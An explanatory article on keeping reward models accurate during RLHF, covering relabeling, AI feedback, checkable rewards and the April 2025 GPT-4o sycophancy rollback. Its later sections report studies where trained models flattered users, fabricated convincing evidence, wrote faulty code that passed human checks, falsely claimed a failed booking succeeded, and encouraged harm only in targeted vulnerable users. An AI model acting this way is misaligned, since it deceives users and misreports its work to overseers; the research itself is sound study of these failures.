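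### Reweighting the old labels

The reweighting method of Ackermann and colleagues, mentioned at the start, retrains the reward model on the old labels during the run. It rests on an identity. For any loss, with P₀ as the old distribution and P₁ as the new one,

average of loss under P₁ = average of (P₁/P₀) · loss under P₀.

If 10% of the labeled pairs contain long answers and the current policy would produce such pairs half the time, each of those pairs gets a weight of 5 and every other pair gets a weight of 0.56. The probability that people prefer one answer to the other appears in both P₁ and P₀, so it cancels. The method therefore needs no new judgments, as long as people's preferences between any two answers stay the same.

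Such weights can vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001 in their language-model experiments. A pair that has become e¹⁰⁰ times less likely should have almost no weight, but with this exponent it keeps about 90% of its weight. The retrained reward model must therefore be learning from nearly the same mixture of labels as before.

The gains were still considerable. On Reddit summaries, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning, according to a simulated labeler. On chatbot instructions, the improvement was smaller, from 21.3% to 24.5%.

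After each stage, the team also reset the reference point for the KL penalty to the latest policy, instead of keeping the original one, and this may explain most of the gain. In a separate single-run test on summaries, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%, resetting the reference point alone raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without any change to the reward model. Weakening the original penalty did not do as well.

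Ackermann and colleagues also tested their own version of an earlier method from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, which adds synthetic labels to fresh samples. Their version beat ordinary reinforcement learning in only one of four comparisons.

### Making the judge tell new answers apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, start from a different symptom. As training progressed, their reward model gave increasingly similar scores to different answers from the policy, so it offered less guidance about which to prefer. MetaRM retrains it to separate these answers while still fitting the old human comparisons. For k answers to one prompt, with scores r₁ to r_k, it measures separation by

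J = (2/k²) · the sum, over all pairs i < j, of σ(|r_i − r_j|).

With two answers, J is 0.25 if their scores are equal and 0.37 if they differ by 1 point. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Take a batch of unlabeled answers from the current policy and compute J with the reward model's present parameters θ.
2. Make a trial move that increases the separation: θ′ = θ + η · ∇J(θ), where η sets the size of the move.
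3. Compute the ordinary loss L on a batch of old human comparisons, using the trial parameters θ′.
4. Return to θ and update it with the gradient found there: θ ← θ − α · ∇L(θ′), where α is the learning rate.

The reward model thus learns to fit the human labels even after a push that spreads out the scores of the new answers. For a small trial move,

L(θ′) ≈ L(θ) + η · ∇L(θ) · ∇J(θ).

The last term is negative when spreading the new scores also improves the fit to the old labels.

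J does not depend on which of the new answers people would prefer. In the invented news-summary example, a reward model that had learned to score longer summaries higher could widen the gap between its scores for a 120-word summary and an 80-word one and still fit every old comparison. MetaRM can restore a judge's ability to distinguish answers, but only the old labels determine which answers it scores higher.

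Dou and colleagues repeated the process with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using Anthropic's and OpenAI's old human comparisons. In each round, people compared the policy's answers to 100 prompts with those of the starting model. These are the policy's wins, with ties counted separately:

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
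| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

The best policies also beat ordinary reinforcement learning, by 58% to 18% on harmlessness, 67% to 5% on helpfulness and 54% to 27% on summaries. But the team doesn't report results for a policy trained for several rounds against an unchanged reward model, so some of the advantage may have come from the extra training.

With 100 prompts, each final drop could be due to chance, but GPT-4's ratings fell at the same points on all three tasks, which makes a real decline more likely. The reward did not show this decline in the fourth round of dialogue training, where it kept growing. Dou and colleagues relied on people or GPT-4 to tell when to stop. They published the method at the AAAI conference as *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025).

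### What better training on old labels cannot fix

A test from May 2026 gives some idea of how much accuracy a reward model loses on unfamiliar comparisons. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, mainly studied large reward models that learn from a smaller model's labels. For reference, they also trained 8-billion-parameter models directly on each dataset's original labels. These are the Llama models' accuracies on three datasets about helpfulness:

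| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic's data | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic's data | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

In every column, the model trained on that dataset's own labels did best. Across all tests, including those on harmlessness, training on another dataset's original labels lowered scores by an average of 5.2 percentage points. Le and colleagues also developed a method that keeps a reward model's internal representations close to what they were before preference training. With this method, learning from the smaller model's labels lowered scores by only another 0.2 points, but most of the loss from changing datasets remained.

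The datasets differ in prompts, answer length and labelers' standards, so this is a larger change than one round of training would cause. Preferred answers, for example, average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data. Still, the results suggest that Dong and colleagues' judge held up fairly well because it was trained on ten datasets, so a new policy's answers were more likely to resemble something in them.

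### How much comes from the samples and how much from the people

Fresh samples alone can improve a policy nearly as much as the first pass over the labels. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the first pass of DPO added 4.2 points and two rounds of new samples added 3.8, with 3.5 of those coming in the first round. A policy can learn only so much from a fixed judge, and after that, further rounds mostly give it more chances to exploit the judge's errors.

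New judgments kept improving the policy for longer. When Nvidia's simulated labeler judged new answers throughout training, the 70-billion-parameter policy's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts rose from 85.5% after one round to 93.8% after three. The same model supplied the rewards and the final grades, so the result shows that continued labeling can improve answers by the labeler's own standards, but not that people would have preferred them.

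Sun and colleagues also tested what was essentially batched labeling. Before each round, the policy wrote a whole batch of answers and the simulated labeler judged them, and training then used only that batch. This did somewhat worse than sampling continuously, but the gap shrank with each round. Continuous sampling within a round seems to matter less if the judgments are renewed every round. They advise developers with a strong reward model or an automatic way to check answers to sample continuously, and those with enough human labelers to collect new comparisons in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 3.

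The evidence favors using a fixed judge for the first round or two, provided the labels it was trained on cover the kinds of answers the policy will write, and collecting new human judgments after that. The number of rounds is a rough guess because the experiments used different models and measures. None of them compared a policy trained on human judgments with one trained on a fixed reward model's judgments, using equally fresh samples for both, so they don't settle how much the human judgments add.

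## Replacing human comparisons with AI feedback and checkable rewards

A policy's newest answers need new judgments, which don't have to come from people. A language model can compare answers by following written instructions, and for some tasks a program can check whether an answer is right. Both can keep up with the policy throughout training, which no group of labelers could do. If their judgments are sound, developers could stop collecting human comparisons without needing a reward model that stays accurate as the policy changes.

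### Sixteen principles in place of harmlessness labelers

Anthropic tried AI feedback in December 2022, eight months after publishing its weekly retraining experiment. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained chatbots with up to 52 billion parameters to be harmless, using 16 principles they wrote instead of human labels of harmful answers. One principle was to choose the less harmful of two answers, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.

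The researchers began with a model trained on human comparisons to be helpful, even when a request was dangerous. The model answered prompts designed to provoke bad behavior, then criticized and rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly chosen principle each time. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers and on ordinary helpful ones to produce the starting policy.

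The next stage was ordinary RLHF with a different labeler:

1. The starting policy wrote two answers to each of 182,831 provocative prompts.
2. A language model, called the feedback model, received each pair as a multiple-choice question, together with one randomly chosen principle.
3. The probabilities it gave to options A and B became the label.
4. The team trained a reward model on these labels, mixed with human comparisons about helpfulness, and then trained the policy against it.

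Suppose the feedback model gives option A a probability of 0.30 and option B a probability of 0.10. The label is then 75% to 25%, and the loss becomes

loss = −0.75 · log σ(Δ) − 0.25 · log σ(−Δ), where Δ = r(A) − r(B).

The loss is smallest when A leads by 1.1 points, whereas with an all-or-nothing label it would keep falling as the lead grew. The graded labels gave much better results. Having the feedback model write out its reasoning before choosing made it almost certain of every choice, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. Limiting the labels to between 40% and 60% helped, since no comparison then had a target lead of more than 0.4 points.

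Anthropic still relied on people to judge helpfulness. Their 135,296 comparisons made up 43% of those used to train the reward model. People also wrote 42,496 of the provocative prompts, and a language model produced the rest by imitating examples.

The AI comparisons were also collected only once, all on answers from the starting policy, and overoptimization followed. Policies trained for too long scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative prompts. Anthropic's earlier policies, trained on human harmlessness labels, had overreacted in much the same way.

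Bai and colleagues could have had the feedback model compare the overtrained answers too, without hiring anyone. Instead, they rewrote some principles to discourage overreactive and accusatory answers, which seemed to improve the policy's behavior. Somebody had to look at the answers and recognize the fault, but a few new sentences in the principles could then change a large share of the labels.

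### A comparison with human labels

The same paper compares AI and human labels for harmlessness in a fairly controlled way. Anthropic also trained policies on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the same prompts for reinforcement learning in every run. People had written 14% of these roughly 1.28 million prompts. Workers then talked with the finished models and compared their replies, making 10,274 judgments of helpfulness and 8,135 of harmlessness across 24 versions. They found the policies trained with AI feedback significantly more harmless than those trained on human labels, and less harmful at a given level of helpfulness.

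However, the policies trained with AI feedback started from the model that had already learned from rewritten answers, while those trained on human labels started from a pretrained model. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from the rewriting stage.

The human labels also reflected an older standard. When Anthropic collected them, it asked workers only which answer was more harmful, and a refusal such as "I can't answer that" did well. For the new evaluation, it told workers that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained the objection to the request. The policies trained on human labels had therefore learned to give answers that the evaluators now rated lower.

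A fairer test would have used a reward model trained on new human comparisons made under the new instructions, which Anthropic didn't collect. So the result mainly supports the claim that developers can change their standards more quickly when the standards are in writing. It doesn't establish that a language model judges harm better than people do. *Constitutional AI* lists the ability to change standards quickly among its aims, and OpenAI could have used that ability when its priorities for InstructGPT changed between training and evaluation.

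Anthropic also tested AI judges on 438 pairs of answers that its researchers had written and ranked. Language models that reasoned before choosing were nearly as accurate as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that models larger than 52 billion parameters would match them. But as with reward models, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is weak evidence of how a judge will handle heavily optimized answers.

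### Answers that a program can check

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek went further and avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks in mathematics, programming and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, and gives two reasons for this choice. DeepSeek's researchers had found learned reward models prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. Retraining the reward models would also have taken a lot of computing and complicated the process. In giving this second reason, DeepSeek assumed that training a reward model once would not be enough.

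DeepSeek used these prompts and rewards for R1:

| Prompts | Number | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Match with a known answer |
| Programming contests | 17,000 | Hidden test cases |
| Bugs in real software | 8,000 | Unit tests |
| Multiple-choice science | 22,000 | Match with the correct option |
| Logic puzzles | 15,000 | Automatic check |
| General helpfulness | 66,000 | Reward model trained on AI comparisons |
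| Harmlessness | 12,000 | Reward model trained on answers marked safe or unsafe |

R1-Zero trained only on rewards computed by rules. It earned one reward for a correct answer and another, with equal weight, for placing its reasoning and its answer inside the required tags. For each question the policy wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared every reward with the others in the group:

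advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation).

If we count only the reward for correctness and 4 of the 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training (10,400 steps of 512 answers each), roughly 20 times as many as InstructGPT generated during reinforcement learning. No person had to judge any of R1-Zero's answers. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

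Checking a solution against a known answer works equally well whether the starting model or a heavily trained policy wrote it, because the reward doesn't depend on labeled outputs that the policy might move away from. Every 400 steps, DeepSeek replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest policy, so the penalty never held R1-Zero near its starting point. With a reward model trained on the starting model's answers, this would have removed an important protection against the policy moving away from those answers.

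Checkable rewards have limits too. A policy that guesses on a four-option science question gets full marks a quarter of the time, and a test suite can pass a program that fails on inputs the tests don't cover. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine.

Programming checks can also rely on earlier human work. To build examples for the first stage of R1's training, DeepSeek gathered 7,655 contest problems whose official test cases weren't public, and had a language model write programs that generated new tests. The team used people's correct submissions to remove invalid tests and their incorrect submissions to find tests that exposed mistakes.

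DeepSeek wanted readable reasoning as well as correct answers. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also added a reward based on the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent but slightly lowered coding performance. DeepSeek used it anyway because people preferred readable reasoning.

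### Four hundred steps with a learned reward

DeepSeek still needed learned rewards for requests such as creative writing and role-playing. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general chat model, judged the answers in the helpfulness data. For each prompt, the model first wrote an answer, then compared the two candidate answers with its own, wrote an explanation and gave a verdict.

The team took precautions against known biases. Language-model judges can favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, so DeepSeek-V3 judged every pair four times, with the answers in random order each time, and the team averaged the scores. All four judgments of a pair still have a 1 in 8 chance of using the same order. The team kept only pairs whose scores clearly differed, and made sure that the chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths across the dataset. It trained the reward model once, on the remaining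 66,000 pairs.

DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning. If each step still had 512 answers, those 400 steps produced about 205,000 answers, as many as Meta's longest PPO runs for Llama 2. The reward models scored only some of these answers, since the prompts also included reasoning tasks.

*DeepSeek-R1* explains that longer training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, fell. The drop shows that the model's reasoning got worse, but not whether people also found its answers less helpful.

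The short exposure seems to have been useful. Over the whole last stage, R1's win rate, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo, rose from 62.1% to 87.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 75.6% to 92.3% on Arena-Hard. But DeepSeek-V3 had labeled the training pairs using Arena-Hard's own judging prompt, so the reward model may have learned that test's specific criteria. Human votes provide more independent support. On Chatbot Arena, a public site, users choose between the answers of two anonymous models. A week after its release, R1 shared first place in the site's style-adjusted ranking.

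*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in the version published in *Nature*, concludes that the key to better reasoning is hard questions, a reliable way to verify answers and enough computing, rather than large-scale human annotation. This conclusion applies to tasks with a reliable check. For other tasks, DeepSeek had people create example answers and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. It had not found a learned reward that stays reliable during longer training, and relied on stopping early, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT.

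### Rubrics and a critic that keeps learning

Many tasks have no single correct answer but do have criteria that can be written down. A language model can use a list of such criteria, called a rubric, to judge answers. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, combined rubrics with checkable tasks to train its model K2. Its announcement on the Kimi website gives mathematics and competitive programming as typical checkable tasks, and writing a research report as one that usually can't be checked.

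According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), K2 judges its own answers on tasks without checkable answers. Moonshot first trained it as a critic on a mix of public and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, K2 writes several answers to a prompt, and the critic compares them in pairs using rubrics. General rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity. Other rubrics forbid particular habits, and Moonshot's data team wrote additional ones for specific kinds of instruction.

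The critic also keeps learning while the policy trains. K2 writes new answers to checkable tasks, programs determine which are right, and the critic learns from the results. Moonshot reports that the critic's standards therefore change along with the policy, and that this loop uses no new human comparisons.

Checking a new answer with a program provides new information, which a fixed judge's scores do not, but only about correctness. This information might help the critic notice a faulty argument in a research report, but it is harder to see how training on equations would help it recognize a dull poem. Moonshot says that the gains carry over to subjective tasks, but does not compare its critic with one that stopped learning.

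Two of the rules in K2's rubrics forbid opening an answer with a compliment to the user and explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot added these rules to prevent reward hacking, so its researchers had presumably seen or expected such habits. It controlled length separately, without a judge, by setting a maximum number of tokens for each type of task. During training, it cut off and penalized any answer that went over the limit.

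Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may sound certain when it should not, because the rubrics discourage disclaimers and reward direct answers. InstructGPT, by contrast, hedged too much. A written rule is much easier to inspect and change than the combined effect of thousands of labelers' choices, but a poorly chosen rule can do more damage than one careless labeler because it applies everywhere.

Researchers have begun to automate the revisions as well. In *AMARIS* (2026), a language model examines the policy's outputs during training for signs of gaming, such as filling an answer with the rubric's keywords, flattering the user or writing too much. It then decides whether to patch the rubric or raise its standard. *Reward Engine* (2026) does more of the checking before training. It tests a reward against counterexamples, repairs it, and accepts a repair only after checking it against the cases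 collected so far. The reward is then frozen while in use, which makes it easier to inspect, but it can't be corrected if the policy discovers a trick during training.

### Does a model judge only repeat old human labels?

A skeptic could argue that AI feedback still depends indirectly on older human labels. The version of Anthropic's feedback model that wrote out its reasoning had been trained on human helpfulness comparisons. K2's critic started from preference datasets. DeepSeek found that the web pages used to pretrain its base model included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which were trained partly on human labels. If those labelers preferred long or confident answers, an AI judge could have indirectly acquired the same bias.

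*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes the rewards from judges in specialized fields as "human-grounded" because medical records, conversations and rubric standards determine what the judges learn to reward.

But a judge that learned from old labels doesn't necessarily have the same weaknesses as a reward model. Developers can tell a language model to penalize padding, and its pretraining data includes concise and padded writing of every length. It could mark down the padded 120-word news summaries from the earlier example even if nobody had ever compared such summaries. Instructions can also override a preference learned from old labels, as they did when Anthropic rewrote its principles.

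This works well for unfamiliar outputs if someone knows what to warn the judge about, but optimization tends to find faults that nobody anticipated. DeepSeek could not detect the problem from its helpfulness reward and needed a separate measure, performance on Codeforces, to see it. In *Alignment Tampering*, new rankings from GPT-4.1 were also slow to correct the bias.

Using one model as both policy and critic may make matters worse. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models from the same pretraining run tend to share mistakes, and K2's critic and policy are even more closely related. If K2 has learned something false, it could write a false statement and then approve it as the critic. Checkable tasks help correct such errors in the areas they cover. Moonshot also trained a separate judge to find factual claims unsupported by the available evidence, and added a check for answers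 that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

### What people still do

It is hard to say how many human comparisons the leading developers still collect, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or existing reward models instead of human data, because good human data is difficult to collect.

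Developers who buy human comparisons still collect them in rounds. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks go largely to calibration, and teams expect to discard more of the early data for poor quality. They hope for the largest improvements near the end. Like Meta, he stresses that the answers being compared should come from current models. In late 2024, Meta still used new human comparisons about once a month for the social chatbot described in *CharacterFlywheel*.

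Elsewhere, people have moved to other tasks, some of which they must repeat for every new model. For example, checkable problems become less useful for training as the policy improves. If a policy solves a problem 99% of the time, all 16 answers in a group will be right about 85% of the time. The rewards are then equal, and the policy learns nothing from the group. The same happens with problems that are far too hard. Moonshot therefore tested problems on an earlier version of K2 and kept only those of moderate difficulty. A stronger model would need a harder selection, and eventually harder problems.

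This fits Lambert's account that, apart from collecting preferences, developers now use people mainly to create prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Writing a difficult problem with a known answer takes an expert more work than choosing the better of two replies would take a labeler. But a program can then check any number of attempts at the problem, while a comparison covers only two replies.

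Principles and rubrics last longer because a developer can give the same list to the next model's judge and revise it only when standards change or a new fault appears. New kinds of task need additional criteria. Moonshot's data team, for example, wrote complex instructions together with rubrics for judging the responses. People also wrote the first set of prompts for K2's safety training, covering risks such as violence and fraud. One model then turned these into more sophisticated attacks, and another judged whether the attacks succeeded.

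In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi breaks down its reinforcement learning by task: 68% coding, 13% aesthetic design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% following information in the prompt. Aesthetic design is still a matter of taste, because tests can show that a web page works but not that it looks good.

People also still judge finished models. Anthropic collected more than 18,000 human comparisons to evaluate its models in *Constitutional AI*, and Moonshot cites over 3,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users as evidence of K2's quality. Companies can also gather preferences from their own users by showing two answers side by side or adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lambert notes that some companies use this feedback only to evaluate models, while others train on it directly.

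## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: fresh feedback that made a model worse

ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons give OpenAI a steady supply of free human judgments of its current models. In April 2025 the company added a reward based on these ratings when it updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The new version flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

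### What OpenAI changed, and what its tests showed

OpenAI trains such updates on several rewards at once, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The rewards measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written principles, and whether users like them. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them when it shouldn't.

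Users never see the answers a model produces during training, so OpenAI presumably trained a separate model to predict how users would rate them, though it doesn't describe this step.

Before the release, most offline tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions.

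*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), also reports that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

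OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

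OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the earlier version, from late March, was sycophantic too, which the reward added in April can't explain. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with any single change removed, so it's unclear how much damage the thumbs ratings did on their own. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

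OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It planned an extra testing phase for volunteers.

### Labeler error and reward-model error

Call an answer's true quality q, the approval people give it h, and the reward model's score r, all on the same scale. The reward model's total error then has two parts:

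r − q = (r − h) + (h − q).

The first part is reward-model error, the gap between the reward model's scores and the judgments of the people it imitates. Relabeling reduces this error, as Anthropic's and Meta's experience suggests. The second part is labeler error, the gap between what people approve and what is good. Fresh labels from the same people don't change labeler error for any given answer, but they can raise the average by leading the policy to write more of the answers people overrate.

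Suppose users approve of 70% of frank answers, which have a quality score of 3, and 80% of flattering ones, which have a score of 1. The policy flatters 10% of the time. A reward model trained on few flattering answers might score both kinds equally, in which case training against it wouldn't change how often the policy flatters. New ratings make the reward model more accurate by adding the 10-percentage-point difference in approval. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, that difference multiplies the odds of flattery by e², or 7.4, so the optimal policy under this reward flatters 45% of the time. The more accurate reward model therefore raises average approval from 71% to 74.5% but lowers average quality from 2.8 to 2.1.

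This would look like an improvement in an A/B test, because OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and how much people use the model. These all depend on what users like, so the tests would miss the same problems as the reward.

### How much people prefer agreement

Two years earlier, Anthropic researchers had looked for this kind of labeler error in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons using 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful. A formula based on these features predicted the labelers' choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than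 about 6 percentage points, and labelers also favored truthful replies.

The team then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 gave a persuasive reply that agreed with the user a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

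If people had reliably chosen the truth, more human labels could have fixed the reward model. Workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the corrections that came with explanations, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so Sharma and colleagues expected them to be more reliable judges than users who did.

Human preferences weren't the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, and picking the replies its reward model scored highest reduced some kinds of sycophancy.

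Agreement can also be the right response. To account for this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The figures below are the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user's claim, minus the share in which it agreed less.

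| Source of the judgments | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hired workers | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters only weakly prefer agreement, and much of that preference is for agreement with claims that deserve it. This weakens the argument that human feedback in general teaches models to flatter. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, because real users judge replies to their own prompts, and its voters rewarded unwarranted agreement the most. But the three groups judged different conversations, so differences between the raters may not explain the whole gap.

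### Wrong answers that people approve

Labelers also make errors when they can't tell whether an answer is right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They gave people 3 minutes to check each answer and 10 minutes to check each program.

For the questions, they used a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another trained on human judgments of arguments about such stories. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because human checkers tended to write only a few simple tests. The table shows how training changed people's approval. The last two columns cover only questions or problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

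| Task | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the checkers wrote. When models trained on true correctness were wrong, they misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the others to mislead people.

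How far this applies to ordinary training is disputed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories. The policy could therefore still learn to sound convincing, but had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

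They reran the setting with the general reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing text does not fully explain the original result.

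The critique, published by ICLR Blogposts, didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation, though their paper hadn't mentioned these limits. People who couldn't check the facts did approve more of the wrong answers in their study, but the study probably overstates how much this would happen in a well-built system. A reward model that has never seen the story would be no better at identifying the correct answer, even if its judgments were fresh.

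### Repeated training on simulated users' ratings

Half a year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried repeated rounds of training on thumbs ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). In each round, language models playing the users talked with the latest policy and rated its answers. The team then trained the policy directly on those ratings, without a separate reward model, using KTO, which needs single ratings instead of comparisons. Stale labels can't explain what happened, because each round's ratings were of the current policy's own answers.

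In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users tended to give low ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted to hear that. This happened within a few rounds, even though the team started with a version of Llama 3 that already had safety training.

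The harm persisted when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such answers. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and behaved well with everyone else. The problem would barely show in an average over all users, and the model scored about the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

Adding ordinary safety data, which in one case made up as much as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. The team also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by mentioning the weather.

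Williams and colleagues simulated their users and designed some of them to reward harmful answers, so the experiment shows what repeated training on such users' ratings can do, but not how common such users are. The team expects paid annotators to be harder to exploit, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge it and can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. Annotators who chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's did in 2022, give it more information about themselves. Carroll, who worked on both this experiment and the critique of Wen and colleagues, makes the same distinction between user and annotator feedback in the critique.

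### Better feedback as a remedy

A defender of relabeling could reply that the harm came from the kind of feedback OpenAI used, not from its freshness. Thumbs ratings come from untrained users, who rate answers to their own questions, usually without seeing an alternative. In 2019, OpenAI's labelers rewarded summaries that copied sentences. OpenAI then trained and supervised its labelers more closely, and the next year's summaries were much better.

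Changing the standard for scoring answers can reduce sycophancy even without new labels. When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored, the replies it picked were consistently less sycophantic. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported in October 2026 that the share of sycophantic answers on OpenAI's targeted tests fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

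Experts can also recognize failures that users miss. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts helped reduce undesirable responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

Written standards can introduce the same fault, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used AI judges to train a 3-billion-parameter model, with rubrics that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that de-emphasized those values.

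The reply is largely right. The labels that Sharma and colleagues analyzed date from Anthropic's 2022 project, so a developer who relied on them without collecting more would still inherit the workers' preference for agreement. But fresh feedback from mistaken raters can add to the problem, because each round lets the policy try new answers on them and learn which ones they overrate, as happened with the simulated users.
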